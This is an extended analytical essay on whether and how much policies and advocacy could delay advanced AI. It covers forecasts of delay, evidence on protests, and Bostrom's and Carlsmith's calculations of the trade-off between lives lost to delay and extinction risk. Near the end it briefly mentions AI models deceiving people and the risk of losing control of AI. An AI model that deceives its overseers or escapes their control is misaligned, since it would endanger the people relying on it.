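In 2023 Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who studied the compute behind algorithmic innovations) estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no regulation. His figures imply an expected delay of at least one to five years from these restrictions alone.

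Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments might ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They might impose rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Or they might keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down some of its nuclear plants for three months, then made the shutdown part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett thought a temporary AI pause would probably be extended too, because nobody can prove that a new system is safe and because the overhang would make restarting look more dangerous the longer the pause lasted.

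His other arguments suggest a shorter delay. He expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to make training affordable for more and more people. Even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress might cancel the increase within about a decade. A country that broke the ban could become extremely rich, so he thought maintaining a ban for more than a few decades might require a global police state. His estimate is a personal judgement made before the events of 2026, and its fivefold range is wide even for a personal judgement.

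In 2026 the blogger Bayesian Investor made more detailed assumptions to estimate how a pause would affect share prices. In his scenario, an international agency severely restricts large data centres for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on AI training falls by 90%, and progress becomes five times slower. He chose the factor of five to represent an effective but imperfect pause and didn't derive it from a model of AI research, but it is close to the factor of about 6 that the AI Futures Project calculated for a tenfold cut in compute.

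At a fifth of its normal speed, AI makes 0.4 years' progress in the two years and falls 1.6 years behind. But Bayesian Investor also assumed that regulation would continue after the pause. The assumptions give these delays for a milestone that would otherwise have arrived at the start of 2031:

| Regulation after the pause | Speed compared with no regulation | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6 years |
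| Weak | 75% | 2.5 years |
| Moderate (the main assumption) | 50% | 4.2 years |
| Strict | 30% | 7.7 years |

Under the main assumption, the rules that follow the pause cause more of the delay than the pause itself. A campaign that won the pause might also deserve credit for those rules if governments would not have written them otherwise.

A pause could also have lasting effects without any later regulation. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress currently depends on investors' momentum, and that a pause would probably end that momentum, leaving only slow hardware improvements to move AI forward. Gan's model instead assumes that investment continues, so companies keep buying chips throughout a twelve-month pause and make up more than half of the lost time. Either is possible until investors have lived through a pause, so estimates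 of $D$ for the same pause can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Asking forecasters for both dates

One could ask experts when they expect a milestone with and without a policy, instead of building a model. Some existing forecasts already provide the estimate without the policy. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development.

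Prediction markets can help estimate how likely a policy is. On Manifold, people bet on whether governments will pause the largest training runs before AGI, and on whether an international pause will be in force on 1 January 2028. But if a campaign raised the chance of a pause by one percentage point, its effect would be very hard to distinguish from everything else that moves the market price.

A survey that asks for both dates must also be worded carefully. Suppose a forecaster considers two futures equally likely:

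- AI advances quickly and AGI would arrive in 2028. Governments are alarmed, and there is a 60% chance of a pause.
- AI advances slowly and AGI would arrive in 2036. There is a 10% chance of a pause.

In either future, a pause would delay AGI by exactly one year. But the forecaster should give an average arrival date of 2030 if there is a pause, because a pause would be a sign of fast progress, and the middle of 2033 if there isn't. Subtracting one date from the other suggests that the pause brings AGI forward by more than three years.

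The survey should therefore ask what would happen if a policy were imposed regardless of how fast AI was advancing, or ask for the length of the delay directly. It also has to say exactly what the policy allows. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, had seen no great analysis of how much a pause would reduce capabilities or economic growth, and suggested a pause defined specifically enough for forecasters to estimate its effects. Developers would stop training frontier models, but people could still adapt existing ones with perhaps a hundredth of the original compute each year, improve the software around them and reorganise their companies to use them. Forecasters would estimate the loss over one year, five years and longer.

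### Whether advocacy delays AI at all

So far, $\Delta p$ and $D$ have been positive, but a campaign might make a restriction less likely or speed up AI in some other way. If there is a 60% chance that it raises a law's probability by one percentage point and a 40% chance that it lowers it by one, the expected change is 0.2 percentage points, and the expected delay falls from 1.2 days to less than six hours. If the chances were reversed, the campaign would be expected to bring AI forward.

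Critics said that the 2023 letter added to the hype about AI, and earlier warnings may have done the same. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence since the early 2000s, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and played a part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was well placed to know why people founded OpenAI. In a comment on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, the donor Michael Dickens raised a similar worry, guessing that a better explanation of how AI speeds up AI research would make more people want to do it.

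This evidence is mainly about the years when few people took AGI seriously. A warning then could introduce a founder or an investor to the idea. By 2026 investors were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so they would hardly learn anything new from a protest outside an AI company. Governments could react more strongly, because a public campaign could persuade officials that AI matters to national power and lead them to subsidise it.

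A pause could also provoke a backlash. In Bayesian Investor's model, American share prices fall by 27.8% when a pause begins, and he expects this drop to create moderate political pressure to weaken the pause. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless afterwards and make governments less willing to try again.

The best evidence about protests comes from other political movements. Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the conservative Tea Party rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people away in some places, more or less at random, and Republicans gained fewer votes there in the 2010 elections than where it stayed dry. Omar Wasow found that peaceful civil-rights protests in the 1960s increased support for the Democrats nearby, while violent ones in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans. These studies suggest that protests can change votes and that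 violence backfires. But changing votes is several steps away from passing an AI law, and both movements were far larger than PauseAI.

Dickens, who has donated to PauseAI US, wrote in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that peaceful protests probably help. He also considers a moratorium on frontier AI the best political outcome, and became slightly more confident of that during the year. The head of another organisation that was preparing to raise money called PauseAI "likely to be net-negative" in a comment on Dickens's earlier post, *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. These judgements concern the overall value of the group's work, and someone could believe that PauseAI delays AGI but still think it does harm, for example by making safety advocates seem less credible.

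Another criticism is about what the campaigners would otherwise do. Marcus Abramovitch, replying to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024), argued that a pause of any meaningful length is extremely unlikely. He pointed out that nearly all regulation slows AI, and that rules such as compulsory safety tests, a register of chips or better protection for model weights also have other benefits. If he is right and the same people could have won one of those rules, we must subtract the delay it would have caused from the effect of campaigning for a pause. But demanding a pause might also make a compulsory safety test look moderate and so help it pass.

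The evidence for either sign of $\Delta p$ is therefore indirect. Yudkowsky's influence shows that a warning can bring founders and money into AI, and the studies of protests show that peaceful campaigns can win votes. Now that AI is already widely known, a peaceful campaign for a specific rule has less scope to bring in founders and money than a general warning had in 2010. A positive $\Delta p$ is therefore more likely than not, but nobody has measured it for any AI campaign.

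### Forecasts that move further than the delays

Forecasters revise their dates for AI by much more than most policies are supposed to delay it. Switching to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date for automated coding three to five years later. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project reported a shift of similar size for Lifland. Over the preceding year, dates on the public forecasting site Metaculus had moved later. Kokotajlo's shift of about a year and a half is more than four times the 126-day delay to superintelligence that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period.

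In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates only slightly but changed their method. They had been using METR's time horizons, although nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up those programmers.

The next shift came five days after METR's 5 November report on Anthropic, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved at least a year earlier in three months. The update also gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

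They inferred from METR's findings that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They then tried several ways of forecasting when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The choice of method therefore changed the date by about 16 months, even though the same evidence was available for each.

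Mowshowitz put the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and worried that some forecasters were overreacting. Naam's evidence from real research tasks also counts against such early dates. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic said it withheld METR's most important evidence because that evidence could have helped competitors.

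Another year of data might not narrow the estimates. When discussing its earlier model, the AI Futures Project expected new evidence to reduce its uncertainty on average, but noted that the uncertainty could grow if AI seemed further away, because the possible dates would be spread over more years. A forecaster who compared his own dates with the AI Futures Project's corrected his after thinking more carefully, and said that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

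Forecasts can drift by a year or more without making an estimated delay of four months equally wrong, because mistakes that move the dates with and without the campaign by the same amount cancel out, as in paired model runs. But because of this drift, nobody can judge a campaign by whether forecasts became later after it. One METR report can move forecasts more than any law now under discussion would.

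Some of the new information also affects how long the delay would be. By the approximation given earlier, a 60-day waiting period would cause about three weeks less delay if AI were already making research 1.7 times as fast, rather than 1.2 times, when the rule began. The rule would have come too late to slow the acceleration from 1.2 to 1.7 times.

A campaign for a law that couldn't start before January 2028 would lose even more value. Suppose a donor had thought the Superhuman AI Researcher had a 70% chance of arriving after that date, and the November evidence reduced this to 40%. Raising the chance of a law with a four-month delay by one percentage point would then be worth about 0.5 days of expected delay instead of 0.9. The law might still delay superintelligence if superintelligence arrived after the law started.

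But the evidence that shortened the forecasts may also have made a law easier to pass. Christiano argued in 2023 that the gains from slowing AI would mostly be lost to faster progress later, but in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that developers should probably slow down now. A campaign has better prospects when people like him support its aim. It also deserves less credit for a law, because METR's findings might have led to one without it.

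## Moral calculations about delay

A campaign that wins a delay does good only if the delay is good. Delaying superintelligence by four months would give researchers more time to make it safe, but would also postpone any benefits, such as cures for diseases. The main attempts to calculate which matters more give very different answers, depending on whether they count everyone who might ever live or only the people alive today.

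### Counting everyone who might ever live

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by developing advanced technology slowly. Stars burn out whether or not anyone uses their energy, and he called this loss "astronomical waste". The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about $10^{13}$ stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling them. If people could live as computer simulations, the figure would be about $10^{29}$ lives per second. Even at the lower rate, we would lose more than $10^{20}$ possible lives in the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day waiting period.

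Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters far more than hurrying, even for someone who thinks it is good to create happy people and that a life matters equally whenever it is lived, and who therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. An existential catastrophe would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so the entire future would be lost instead of a few months of it. Suppose that future would last a billion years, each as valuable as the next. Raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom put the figure at over ten million years because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of 126 days would remove only about one three-billionth of a billion-year future, so its effect on the risk matters far more than its length.

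That isn't yet an argument for slowing AI, because a delay can also increase existential risk. Superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which remain while we wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares these dangers with the danger from AI itself. In an invented example, other threats have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining AI risk each year. If the AI risk is 10%, waiting a year removes 0.5 percentage points of AI risk and adds 0.1 points of other risk, so it is worth waiting. Once the AI risk has fallen to 2%, another year removes only as much risk as it adds. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

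The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that how much harm a delay does also depends on what eventually ends humanity. Suppose all progress happens a year late. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, the delay adds a year like the present and removes a year from the end, when life may be far better. But if some future invention will destroy humanity, the delay may postpone that too, in which case people gain an extra year like the present without losing a later one.

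Bostrom's 2003 estimate assumes a fixed end date, because the stars will burn out at the same time however fast humanity progresses. Ord thinks we know too little about how humanity will end to be confident that speeding up progress in general is good. By the same reasoning, we can't assume that slowing all progress is bad. His analysis applies less directly to a law that slows AI while safety research continues, because the law changes the order in which advances arrive. Ord considers changing that order more promising than making all advances arrive earlier or later together.

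### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only the interests of existing people count. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because it harms the people it kills, and the loss of future generations doesn't matter. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will otherwise die.

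His simplest model has only two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that death rate forever would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

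$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

In a footnote, Bostrom adds that $x$ can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic used this to point out that, in the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because in the second the survivors could have descendants.

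Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that such killing leaves survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. The distinction between killing and allowing is a weak defence for the developers, because they would be choosing to launch. The critic's point also applies to Bostrom's more complicated models, in which the best launch date can still leave a large risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, then under his formula the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%.

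### How long existing people should wait

That result comes from a model in which people can wait for AI to become safer but may die in the meantime. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate now, $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, and $r$ the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

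Once the risk of catastrophe from launching AI is low enough, waiting loses more lives than it saves. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and that people have an average of 40 years left to live, which gives a death rate of 2.5% a year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of benefiting from an immediate launch, so the loss is also two percentage points. The gain and loss almost cancel, so the best wait is short.

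The table gives waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, together with the risk at which the formula favours launching.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
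| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people gain too little by waiting, and if it improves very quickly, they don't need to wait long.

The assumed death rate makes the short waits look better than they should. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. His model has more than three times as many people dying in the first year, because it gives everyone the same chance of death at every age. In reality most people now alive will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.75%, a risk that falls by a tenth each year would have to drop to about 6% before launching became the better choice. Starting from 20%, that takes about eleven years instead of eight months. (The true answer would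 be a little different, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.)

#### Discounting and quality of life

Bostrom also varied how people value the extra years. These are the best waits when the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
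| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same discount, life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Same discount, life ten times as good | none | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| Same discount, life twice as good, diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting greatly reduces the value of a very long life. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching from 97% to 44%. Someone who rejects the 97% figure can therefore keep the person-affecting view and care somewhat less about the distant future.

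The better life would be after the launch, the more people lose by waiting, but this effect has a limit because they have to survive the launch to enjoy that life. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if the benefit is infinitely large.

The last row allows for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom took the strength of this aversion from health economics, where researchers ask people to choose between lives of different lengths. The economist Charles Jones studied a related problem, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. Bostrom reports that Jones's answer is also highly sensitive to risk aversion, and that the tolerable risk is much greater if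 the AI also lowers death rates.

#### Priority to the worse off

These calculations treat everyone as having the same interests. But an 85-year-old with cancer can't wait ten years for a safer launch, while a healthy 20-year-old easily can. People who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom argues that if we give extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, the best launch date is earlier than the dates in his tables, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier.

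Giving priority to the worse off could lengthen or shorten the best delay, depending on who counts as worse off. If dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, the best delay would be much longer. The young would then have the stronger claim, because they haven't yet had their 70 years and a failed launch could deprive them of those years. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it seems plausible only while old age usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

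As evidence that old people still value their lives, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This counts against the idea that life loses its value at 70. But it also suggests that sick old people think they have a lot to lose, which weakens the argument that they should be more willing to gamble.

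### Getting to AGI quickly, then pausing

The calculation so far assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that it improves faster once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. In this model, progress slows again as they run out of easy problems.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year and more slowly after that. The best pause before deployment depends on today's risk:

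- about four months if the risk is 5%
- about nine months if it is 20%
- 1.3 years if it is 50%
- five years if it is 95%.

The shortest of these is about as long as the delay a 60-day waiting period might cause, and waiting periods have most of their effect late in development. Someone who counts only existing people could therefore support such a policy, even if the risk is fairly low.

Bostrom also considers a scenario in which people could speed up the five years before AGI. For initial risks of up to 50%, the best plan is to skip those years entirely and then pause, a strategy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The five years would reduce the risk by about 23%, whereas the first 1.3 years with AGI reduce it by 48%. If the risk starts at 50%, going straight to AGI and then pausing for 1.3 years leaves it at 26%. Taking the five years before the same pause leaves it at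 20%, but existing people have to wait five years longer for that improvement.

Much of the argument for speed depends on an assumed burst of safety progress. In Gan's model, the best time for a twelve-month pause was at the start of takeoff, even if improving models made safety research three times as productive. Speeding up is also risky because developers might not be able to stop later. In Bostrom's scenario, if they hurried to AGI and competition then prevented any pause, they would launch with the full 50% risk. He acknowledges that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead.

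The length of the pause should also depend on conditions at the time. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause shrinks from nine months to about four if the death rate doubles once AGI exists, perhaps because AI has made new weapons easier to build. If ordinary medicine had by then given everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, though it would reduce the harm from delay more than almost anything else.

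A fixed-length pause also doesn't adjust to what researchers learn during it. Bostrom modelled a series of tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In this model, developers launch earlier if the results are good and wait longer if they are bad. In one scenario, this lengthened the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduced the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortened the wait by two years but slightly increased the risk. A law that made deployment depend on test results could therefore do more good than one that set a fixed delay, provided the tests were informative and developers couldn't ignore them.

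Bostrom says none of this is enough to support a particular policy. For example, a moratorium with an exemption for national security might move AI development into the military, where there is less public oversight, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks a leading developer that uses its lead to pause would avoid many of these problems, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

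### What life expectancy leaves out

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He said they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can favor either timing, since people with children may prefer a later launch and people with elderly parents an earlier one. This is a reasonable answer for relatives alive today, but the wish for humanity to continue has no similar counterpart favoring an earlier launch. Bostrom agreed that this wish would need a separate analysis, which he had put off.

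Another participant compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who would kill others to survive, and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's existence on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete morality, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. He replied to this participant that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. The participant accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

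A third participant doubted that most people care strongly about the distant future. He cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which respondents didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way, but more did when asked to think about the long-term consequences.

Even modest concern for future generations greatly lengthens the best delay. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and people are willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In Bostrom's basic model, the wait grows from eight months to nearly eleven years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. This sacrifice reduces the risk so much because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, while the risk keeps falling. Bostrom's short delays therefore depend on giving future people almost no weight.

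In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work. He fears that politicians and AI executives will treat it as permission to race ahead, despite its disclaimers. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in the tables. He expects that most would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

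Häggström's main proposal is that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. In reply to Kulveit, Bostrom had argued that a surgical patient makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the risks. That is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't settle who should decide. Under Häggström's rule, a majority could vote for a delay that people who are already dying won't survive, because most people are young or healthy enough to wait. But a surgeon needs permission only to operate, not to refrain, so it seems fair that those who want to launch superintelligence should have to get consent.

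### The case that delay costs lives

Delay could lead to millions of additional deaths even without the 1,400-year lifespans that make Bostrom's argument easy to dismiss. Suppose superintelligence would eventually reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. About 16,000 people would then die each day instead of 170,000. Reaching that point 126 days later would mean about 19 million additional deaths. If superintelligence could prevent only one death in ten, the same delay would still mean about two million additional deaths.

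The total would be the same even if new treatments took years to test and distribute, so that few of these people could be saved. Suppose the death rate would have declined gradually over twenty years, and the whole decline now starts 126 days late. The world then spends 126 more days at the old death rate and 126 fewer at the new one. The additional deaths are spread over the two decades.

These deaths would also be easy for politicians to ignore. The victims would die of cancer, heart disease and old age, as people always have, and no family could show that a particular law was responsible. If a government kept a working cancer drug off the market for four months, we would expect it to have a very good reason. Supporters of delaying AI also need a very good reason, beyond the delay being short.

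The number of deaths a policy causes depends on which milestone it delays. Much of the medical benefit might come from AI well short of superintelligence, and a waiting period would hardly postpone that benefit. A rule that restricted research on more capable models, but let hospitals and drug companies use existing ones freely, would cause fewer deaths than a general freeze that delayed superintelligence by the same amount.

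The figure of 19 million also depends on superintelligence arriving safely. If it kills everyone, a delay gives more than eight billion people another 126 days of life. If the extra time makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely, the delay could save more people than die because of it, though nobody has measured how much a four-month delay would reduce the risk.

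## The objection that the deciding quantities cannot be measured

Two people can agree about whose interests count and still disagree about a four-month delay, because moral theories don't supply the numbers. A sceptic might say that nobody can supply them, and argue as follows:

1. To judge whether a delay is good, we need to know how long it would be, how much risk each month of it would remove and how much benefit it would postpone.
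2. We can't measure the length of the delay or the risk removed per month.
3. So no verdict on the delay, for or against, has any support.

Some people who write about pausing AI accept something close to step 2 without drawing the conclusion. Gan writes that proposals to pace AI depend on "one number that nobody knows", the productivity of safety research. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett says he is "quite uncertain" about the costs and benefits of a brief pause.

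Jan Kulveit came closer to step 3 when he discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with Bostrom. He said the paper's defensible core was a correct calculation that assumes away most of the moral and practical problems and has "close to zero relevance for policy". But he and other critics in the discussion objected mainly to the paper's moral assumptions. Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

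Bostrom's results lend support to the sceptic, because the recommended wait depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that rate. With an initial risk of 50% and a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait is 142 years if safety research removes 0.1% of the remaining risk each year, 29 years if it removes 1%, and about one year if it removes 99%. If it removes none, the best choice is never to launch superintelligence.

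### How much risk a delay has to remove

We can judge a delay without knowing exactly how much risk it removes, as long as we know that the amount is above some threshold. Similarly, we can often tell that a suitcase is under an airline's weight limit without weighing it.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calculated two such thresholds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the eight billion now alive. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, 0.75% of people would die because of a one-year delay, while a superintelligence that causes extinction would kill everyone. So if we count only the lives of existing people, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

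Someone who also counts future generations needs a different threshold. On Bostrom's 2003 figure, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, so a year's delay has to remove only one ten-millionth of a point to be worthwhile. But that figure includes only how much of the future we lose by starting late. Like Binder, Carlsmith also counts the other threats to humanity that remain while we wait. He puts the chance that one of them destroys humanity at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. If superintelligence would end these threats, a year's delay has to remove 0.1 percentage points of AI risk, a million times more than Bostrom's figure implies.

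| What the calculation counts | Risk a one-year delay must remove | Risk a 126-day delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people | 0.75 points | 0.26 points |
| Humanity's survival, with other threats | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| Only the length of a very long future | 0.0000001 points | 0.00000003 points |

The two larger thresholds are probably too high, because they are based on the assumption that superintelligence arrives safely and then removes all other dangers. If there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone, and it would prevent only half of deaths if it doesn't, the threshold for existing lives falls from 0.75 points to 0.3. But the thresholds would rise if the world became more dangerous during the delay. For example, Carlsmith worries that AI will make biological weapons easier to build before defences improve.

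Whether a delay can pass these tests depends on how much risk there is to remove:

| Chance that superintelligence causes extinction | Share of it a year must remove, counting existing lives | Share of it a year must remove, counting humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 2% |
| 1% | 75% | 10% |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% should therefore support a year's delay unless they think the extra year of work would remove less than about a twenty-fifth of the risk. To support the same delay, someone who puts the risk at 1% and counts only existing lives would need to believe that the extra year could remove three-quarters of it, which is much harder to believe. Carlsmith criticises advocates who talk as though restraint is worthwhile even when the risk is 1% or less, no matter how slowly safety research is reducing it.

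He thinks, though he hasn't measured it, that safety research could easily exceed his thresholds for years, but maybe not for decades. The calculation still narrows the disagreement, because an opponent has to claim that the risk is low, that safety research achieves very little with extra time, or that the delay would do some other kind of harm.

### When the length of the delay matters

The length of a delay may not affect whether it is good at all. Suppose each month removes $r$ percentage points of extinction risk, and the break-even threshold is $c$ points per month. The net benefit of a delay of $D$ months is then

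$$(r-c)D$$

percentage points. If $r$ is greater than $c$, a two-week delay and a four-month delay are both good, and if $r$ is smaller, both are bad. A legislator who believes that extra time is worth more than it costs can therefore support a waiting period without knowing whether it would delay superintelligence by two months or by six.

A donor does need to know the length of the delay. Suppose $r$ is 0.1 points. Counting only existing lives, $c$ is 0.0625 points, so each month of delay has a net benefit of 0.0375 points, or three million expected lives. Suppose also that a campaign costs $300,000 and raises the chance of a law by one in 200,000. The campaign saves about 60 lives on average if the law would cause a four-month delay, but only about seven if it would cause a two-week delay. At GiveWell's rate of roughly $10,000 a life, the same money would save 30 people through health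 charities. The donor should therefore fund the campaign if the delay is four months and the charities if it is two weeks, even though both delays have a net benefit.

If a law has fixed costs, legislators also need to know how long the delay would be. Setting up an inspectorate might cost the same whether the resulting delay is a week or a year.

The simple formula assumes that the harms and benefits of delay both grow in proportion to its length. This assumption is reasonable for a few months but not for decades, because researchers are likely to solve the easiest safety problems first. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the first year of delay removes two percentage points and the eleventh removes only 0.7. Making up for a year of deaths takes 0.75 points, so extending the delay beyond ten years would do more harm than good, and a delay of more than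 about 25 years would be worse than no delay.

The value of a pause is also not proportional to its length if starting any pause carries a fixed risk. Suppose each month of a pause removes 0.1 points of extinction risk, but starting the pause carries a 0.5% chance that it becomes permanent, which is what Barnett fears. For someone who thinks losing superintelligence forever would be as bad as extinction, the benefit outweighs the risk only if the pause lasts more than five months. A short pause could therefore be bad even if a longer one would be good.

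The benefit of a pause can also grow less than proportionally with its length without the length determining whether the pause is good or bad. Gan models a pause after which the company resumes the same path. A twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff gives only as much benefit as seven and a half months would at the initial rate. But the danger from the existing model also falls as researchers learn, so the risk added by the pause shrinks in the same proportion as the benefit. If we count only the chance of catastrophe, whether the pause is good or bad therefore depends on when it begins and what the company does during it, not on how long it lasts.

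In Gan's 18-month takeoff, such a pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 15.9. That limit moves to month 16.7 if the company shifts its research compute into safety work during the pause, and to month 14.8 if it uses all its compute to serve customers. After these dates, the model in use is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that waiting adds more risk than new safety knowledge removes.

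### How much risk a month removes

The sceptic has a stronger case about the risk removed per month. Researchers can test whether a new method makes a model deceive people less often. To estimate how much the method lowers the chance of losing control of AI, they would need to know how often such deception leads to catastrophe, and no such catastrophe has happened. Amodei argues that today's models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan agrees that this is a reason for optimism, but points out that it doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on.

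Gan's own estimate is that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of the danger from every later model. It is based on a judgment by the AI Futures Project that strict safety requirements would lower the chance of catastrophe during takeoff from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated these requirements as equivalent to a twelve-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the risk that much.

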